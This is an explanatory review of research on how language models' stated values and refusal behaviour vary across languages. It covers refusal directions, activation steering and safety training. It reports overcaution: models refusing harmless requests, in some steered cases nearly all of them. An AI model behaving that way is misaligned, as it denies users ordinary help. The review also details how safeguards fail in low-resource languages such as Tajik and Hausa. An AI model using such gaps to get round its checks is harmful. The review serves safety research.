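*Do Frontier LLMs Still Express Different Values in Different Languages?*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, found mixed results. The author tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its mini version, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society" in four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, with 20 samples for each combination.

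Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were fairly stable across languages. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. The scores did not always match public opinion among speakers of each language. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, although surveys in China find less acceptance of it than surveys in Western Europe do.

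The shift in scores may also come from the word "society", which a reader may take to mean an Arab society in the Arabic prompt and the United States in the English one. A model could then give different scores while applying the same values, because it is judging different societies. Naming the same society in every prompt would show how much of the shift remains.

The larger models' scores varied more between languages, with an average standard deviation of 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. With four languages, a standard deviation of 6 means a gap of roughly 12 points between the highest and lowest scores. The difference between the models was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so we should not conclude that larger models are less consistent.

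Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly everything between about 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer in all 20 samples. The true refusal rate for that Hindi prompt is therefore very probably above 86% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). But all 20 samples used the same prompt, so a single alarming phrase in the translation could have triggered every refusal. Testing a few different Hindi wordings would show whether the language itself was responsible. Because the refusals left no Hindi scores, Sonnet's low variation presumably describes only the other three languages.

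Refusals can distort a comparison even when models refuse only some of the time. The Argument asked models whether people who dress or act as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. The models often declined, saying they could not express personal opinions, but they typically agreed strongly when they did answer. Only 12% of World Values Survey respondents agree strongly. Refusals also seemed more common in English and French.

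Suppose a model is equally inclined to agree or disagree with a questionnaire's statements in each of two languages, but in one language it refuses to answer whenever it would disagree. Researchers who count only the answers will find 100% agreement in that language and 50% in the other, even though the model's inclinations are the same in both. Studies of values should therefore report the refusal rate with every average.

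### Changing the culture without changing the language

Pourdavood varied the information Claude Sonnet had about the user's culture rather than the language of the questions. The study presented 55 World Values Survey items to Claude, both as direct questions and as requests for advice. Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, but on most items they fell outside the range of all 90 countries compared. For example, if country averages on an item run from 3 to 7 and Claude answers 9, the closest country is the one at 7, but its average does not really match Claude's answer.

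When the user mentioned a cultural background, Claude changed how it presented its answer, but the effect on its position was indistinguishable from zero for all 12 countries tested. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation, made Claude refuse more often but did not change the values in its remaining answers. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, had the same profile.

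This can be consistent with the results for GPT, which changed its answers when researchers asked it to take the role of a Chinese person. Asking a model to play someone is different from telling it whom it is talking to. An assistant could reasonably answer as a Chinese person when asked and still give a Chinese user the same opinion it gives everyone else.

Pourdavood's result is harder to reconcile with that of Opus 4.6, whose scores changed with the language alone. The two studies used different models and questions, so the conflict may not be real. Sonnet 4.6, which is closer to the model Pourdavood tested, had nearly the same scores across the languages where it answered. To compare the effects of language and stated culture properly, researchers would need to give one model the same items in English and Arabic, with and without a statement that the user is Egyptian. If the answers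 changed with the Arabic prompt but not with the statement, the language would have an effect beyond identifying the user's culture.

### From answers to behaviour

Models' self-descriptions are often consistent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) gave models a Big Five test under 2,500 settings each and found satisfactory reliability. In *Chatbots with personality?*, a Mainz University study published in November 2026, seven models described themselves in German ten times each. Their profiles were fairly stable and showed more conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability than those of 70 people.

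A model's answers to a personality questionnaire can be consistent but inaccurate. A model trained to be pleasant could describe itself as agreeable every time and still be rude when a user insists on a mistake. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research on models' personalities for relying on simplified self-reports, with little checking against behaviour.

Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two established personality tests, one of them with 300 questions, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in other tasks. St John's College, Cambridge reports that the profiles of larger, instruction-trained models predicted how they behaved. This is good evidence that questionnaire scores can predict behaviour, though they may not do so for a particular model. Serapio-García warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots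 mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can call itself agreeable and then act aggressively in a task.

*Personality Vector* found that training on extraverted dialogue raised extraversion scores in English, Korean and Chinese. This suggests that the scores respond to at least some real changes in how a model talks. They could still differ between languages for other reasons, such as translation or response style.

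The most relevant behavioural test in a multilingual study is by Lu, Song and Zhang, who also asked GPT to choose advertising slogans. According to MIT Sloan, GPT was more likely in Chinese to favour an insurance slogan about the family over one promising "your future, your peace of mind", which matches the shift in its questionnaire answers. But someone who asks for a slogan in Chinese probably wants to sell insurance to Chinese speakers, so the choice may reflect knowledge of the market more than an interdependent outlook. Asking in both languages for a slogan aimed at the same customers, say in Canada, would remove that explanation.

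A similar test could show whether the shifts in openness matter to users. Researchers would give several models the questionnaire in English and Chinese, then ask them in both languages for something that calls for openness, such as ideas for a short story or an unusual holiday. Bilingual readers would rate how adventurous the suggestions are without knowing which model wrote them. If the models whose openness scores rise most in Chinese also become more adventurous in Chinese, the questionnaire measures a difference users would notice. If not, a gap like the one between 4.74 and 4.03 probably reflects only how ChatGPT-4o answers questionnaires.

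## Refusals in well-resourced and poorly resourced languages

Refusal is a behavior rather than a self-description, and researchers can trace it to a direction in the model's activations. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions across 14 languages. Safeguards are still weaker in some languages, partly because models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. Newer studies of languages with little training text, such as Tajik and Hausa, suggest that their refusal directions can also differ from those of other languages.

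### Computing a refusal direction

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues took English collections of harmful and harmless requests and used Google Translate to turn them into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they ran 128 requests of each kind through a model and recorded its activations just after the user's message, before the reply begins. The direction is again a difference of means, here harmful requests minus harmless ones, which gives a candidate for every layer and token position. The researchers kept the one with the most influence on a refusal score, which compares the probability that the reply opens with a word typical of refusals with the probability that it opens with anything else:

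refusal score = log P(refusal words) − log P(other words)

If refusal words such as "Sorry" have a total probability of 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If the total is 0.5, the score is 0. Each language had its own list of refusal words.

Before computing a language's direction, the researchers discarded harmful requests with a negative score in that language, because the model would probably not refuse them. The direction therefore separates harmless requests from the harmful ones that the model tends to refuse. This makes the estimate cleaner, but the similarity between languages then applies only to cases where refusal works.

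The refusal directions for different languages had consistently high cosine similarities with one another at the layers where the researchers extracted them. Adding the English, German or Thai direction to a model's activations brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most languages. Yoruba was an exception. In Gemma 2 9B, the English direction reduced compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%. Even so, refusal directions seem to vary much less across languages than the assistant axes that Yoo and colleagues compared.

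### How a shared direction can fail

A model can have the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse reliably in only one of them. Suppose it refuses any request that lies above 2.5 along the direction, and we measure two harmless and two harmful requests in each language:

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Difference of means | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1 | 4, 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
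| Second language | 0, 1 | 2, 5 | 3 | 0.29 |

The two directions are identical because harmful requests lie further along on average in both languages. But in the second language, one harmful request lies at 2, and the model answers it.

The last column is a silhouette score, which measures how cleanly a set of points falls into two groups. For each request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Then

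s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The harmful request at 2 is 3 away from the other harmful request and, on average, 1.5 away from the harmless ones. Its score is (1.5 − 3)/3 = −0.5, which is negative because the request is closer to the harmless group than to its own. The language's score is the average over all the requests. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

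English had the highest separation score in all three models that Xinpeng Wang and colleagues examined this way. In Llama 3.1-8B, English scored 0.50, compared with 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups, as in the toy example.

The score is sometimes a poor guide to behaviour, though. Yoruba scored 0.32 in Llama, well above German, although the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. The score uses distances in the whole activation space, so two groups can be distinct in ways unrelated to refusal. They could also be well separated along the refusal direction while both lie below the point where the model refuses. Scores also can't be compared between models, since Gemma had the lowest English score of the three (0.31) but also the lowest rate of compliance in English (0.4%).

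### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova repeated the procedure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic.

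| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Here the separation scores track behaviour well, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. But the comparison covers only five languages and one model, so the scores could reflect how well the model understands each language.

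At layer 30, which Ivanova used, only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. The cosine for Bashkir was about −0.01. But when Ivanova compared every layer, Bashkir matched English best at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at around layers 20 to 25. Comparing only one layer can therefore make the directions for two languages look less alike than they are.

The filter described above may also have made the Bashkir and Tajik directions noisy. The model refused only 8% of harmful requests in Tajik, so finding 128 refusals would take about 1,600 requests. If few examples passed the filter, their average would be unreliable. This would help explain why the two directions had no measurable effect on refusals even in their own languages.

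Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik. By Ivanova's own measure, the Tajik direction had about 63% of the largest possible effect in Belarusian and about 30% in English.

Ivanova also added the English direction to strengthen refusals. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Ivanova calls the effect in Tajik the weakest because so much compliance remains, but the drop of 49 percentage points is the largest of the three. The model can evidently refuse in Tajik when it is shifted along the English direction, but harmful requests in Tajik mostly don't cause that shift on their own.

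Translation errors could explain some of the differences. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. A garbled request may no longer be harmful, in which case answering it is not a failure.

### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, also compares harmful with harmless prompts within each language, which removes the language's fixed offset. The researchers measured how much of the English refusal direction (r_English) remained in the direction for each other language (r_other):

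retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

A share of 100% means that harmful requests move as far along the English direction as they do in English. A negative share means that they move the opposite way. These are the results at layer 16 for literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
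| Qwen 2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%, so the offset cannot be the only reason harmful Hausa prompts lie outside the English unsafe region. Moving the threshold of an English monitor would not make it work in Hausa. The exception is Swahili in Llama, with a share of about 27%. Its cosine is higher, at 0.46, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests is only about 59% as long in Swahili as in English (0.46 × 0.59 ≈ 0.27).

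These results look very different from the near-parallel directions in 14 languages, probably partly because models have seen less Twi and Amharic than German or Thai. The methods also differ. Oppong and colleagues did not limit the comparison to requests that the models tend to refuse, so their directions may represent harmful subject matter more than refusal. They report the main results at one layer, which could miss a match at another layer, as it did for Bashkir. The comparison also assumes that the harmless requests are equivalent in each language. If the Hausa requests covered different topics from the English ones, that alone would lower the cosine.

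Native speakers also rewrote the translated requests to fit local ways of speaking. This barely changed the direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the literal and rewritten versions. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers subtracted the same average for harmless requests from both. Still, unnatural phrasing does not seem to be the main reason for the mismatch with English.

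The match with English did not predict which language had the most refusals. On average, the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of about 1%. The probability was highest in Hausa, at 3.6%, although Hausa had the weakest match with English. It was about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. A low probability does not always mean that a model understood a request and complied with it. Native speakers found answers that were repetitive, switched language or contained corrupted Amharic script. But Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili, so poor understanding cannot explain every failure to refuse.

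### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could recognise harm equally well in every language and still refuse unevenly if recognition and refusal happen in different parts of the model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports this pattern in a multilingual model tested in English and several Indian languages. A classifier could identify the language of a request 99.6% of the time from the first layer's activations, but only 40% of the time from layer 11's, compared with 17% by guessing. In the model's middle layers, which include layer 11, the languages share a direction for harmfulness.

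The change that accompanies a refusal comes after the model separates harmful from harmless requests. It is nearly orthogonal to the direction of that separation, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. The separation is 37.4 units long in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and this weaker signal may be less likely to trigger the later change.

Even at its strongest, the separation was modest, with the two groups' averages 0.95 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 32% of requests. For the model to refuse accurately, its later layers must therefore use other information as well.

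### Strengthening refusals with the English direction

If a model can refuse in Yoruba but Yoruba requests rarely trigger a refusal, developers could shift its activations toward refusal themselves. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested this with a refusal direction computed from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English requests. The method keeps activations from falling below a minimum along that direction, as activation capping does for the Assistant Axis. It needs no training and no text in the target language.

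The benefit must be weighed against the harmless requests the model now refuses. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B at the strongest setting. Igala is a language of north-central Nigeria.

| Language | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
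| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

In Igala, the intervention made the model much more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones. In Hausa, the model refused both at nearly the same rate, so the intervention made it less useful without making it much better at telling them apart. According to Faruna's abstract, Qwen and Mistral refused fewer than 8% of harmless requests, but the full results for Qwen contradict this. Llama-3-8B refused harmless requests even more often. Its refusals of harmful requests rose by 62 to 82 points in the five African languages, but it also refused 98 to 100% of harmless ones.

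In the toy example, adding 1 to every position in the second language moves the harmless requests to 1 and 2 and the harmful ones to 3 and 6, so a model with a threshold of 2.5 would refuse exactly the harmful ones. Setting a minimum of 3 instead would raise the requests at 0, 1 and 2 to 3, and the model would refuse everything. Neither method can separate harmful requests from harmless ones if some harmless requests already lie above harmful ones along the direction.

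The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stronger steering increases refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions it tested differed in how selective they were at moderate strengths but behaved almost identically at high strengths. A comparison between languages should therefore cover a range of strengths, because the best strength for Igala may be far too high for Hausa.

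Faruna reports larger gains in Llama-3.1-70B, of 96 to 100 points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa, but did not measure refusals of harmless requests in that model. A gentler version for Llama-3-8B, which uses a single sparse autoencoder feature, gained 70 points in Igbo and 53 in Hausa, but only 6 in Yoruba. Faruna did not count wrongful refusals with this version, but infers that they are few because it changes the model's word probabilities less. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge hardly fell, but this is weak evidence of how they handle harmless requests in Hausa.

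Some of the gains are not real safety improvements either. When Faruna checked 128 answers by hand, most apparent refusals from the smaller models expressed uncertainty about the language, not concern about harm. Such an answer would be equally unhelpful to a user with a harmless question.

Faruna's conclusion that safety representations have a different geometry in Arabic is doubtful because it relies on a falling refusal rate that may have been mismeasured. Faruna counted Qwen2.5-7B as refusing only 11% of harmful Arabic requests before steering, whereas Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that the same model complied with only 16.3%. The studies used different requests, but a gap this large suggests that one study misclassified many Arabic answers.

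Automatic refusal counts are a known source of error. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that an existing multilingual refusal detector with no coverage of African languages had an F1 score below 70, while a new detector trained on African-language data scored above 90. Until researchers use detectors of that quality, measured differences in refusal rates between English and Hausa may partly reflect how well the software recognises refusals in each language.

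### Safety training in more languages

Training can change how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which steering it along a single direction cannot do. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained open models on multilingual safety examples built from templates, then measured how often they refused harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The researchers left Basque and 15 other languages out of the training to see whether the effect would carry over to them.

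| Language | Apertus, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8% → 6.2% | 6.4% → 5.8% |
| Arabic | 7.5% → 0.0% | 7.1% → 1.2% |
| Bengali | 5.2% → 0.0% | 20.8% → 1.1% |
| Amharic | 14.3% → 0.0% | 25.0% → 0.0% |
| Basque (left out) | 22.1% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 4.9% |

Before this training, Llama wrongly refused harmless requests about four times as often in Amharic as in English. Weak separation can therefore lead a model to refuse ordinary users' harmless requests as well as to answer harmful ones. The problem also occurs in languages with more text. Another model, OLMo, refused 47.9% of these harmless requests in Czech and 10.3% in English.

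The fall in Basque is encouraging because it shows that the effect can extend to a language with no training examples. But a rate of zero is good only if the model still refuses the harmful counterparts, since a model that never refuses anything in Amharic would also score zero.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a more targeted approach that trains only the pathways inside a model that connect safety behaviour across languages. The trained model refused harmful requests in Swahili that the original had answered, and it refused harmless ones about as often as the original. Together with the Basque results, this makes training look more promising than a stronger English push, though training needs suitable data and access to the model's weights.

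### Refusals in current models

Most of the models in these experiments are small and date from 2024, so their failure rates should not be read as estimates for current assistants. In Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 97.84% of answers to harmful requests were harmless, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model refused 0.06% of harmless requests. Anthropic also reports high rates of harmless answers for the later Claude Opus 5, and some of the lowest rates of wrongful refusal among recent models.

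These results show that a model can refuse consistently in languages as different as Hindi and Russian. They may not hold for Yoruba or Tajik, since none of the seven languages is low-resource by its share of web pages. An overall average could also hide a problem in a language with few test requests.

A deployed assistant's refusal rate depends on its safeguards as well as the underlying model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable has additional protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Two assistants with the same internal refusal direction could therefore refuse different requests, and added safeguards could narrow or widen the gap in refusal rates between languages.

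A recent commercial model can also refuse harmless requests in English but not in another language. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini neutral sentence templates about different groups of people. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili, and 61.5% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini never refused in either language. GPT-5.2 therefore did better in Swahili on this test. But English wording may trigger its safeguards while Swahili wording does not, in which case it could also miss harmful requests in Swahili. Testing it on matched harmful and harmless requests in both languages would show whether it judges requests better in Swahili or its safeguards rarely activate there.
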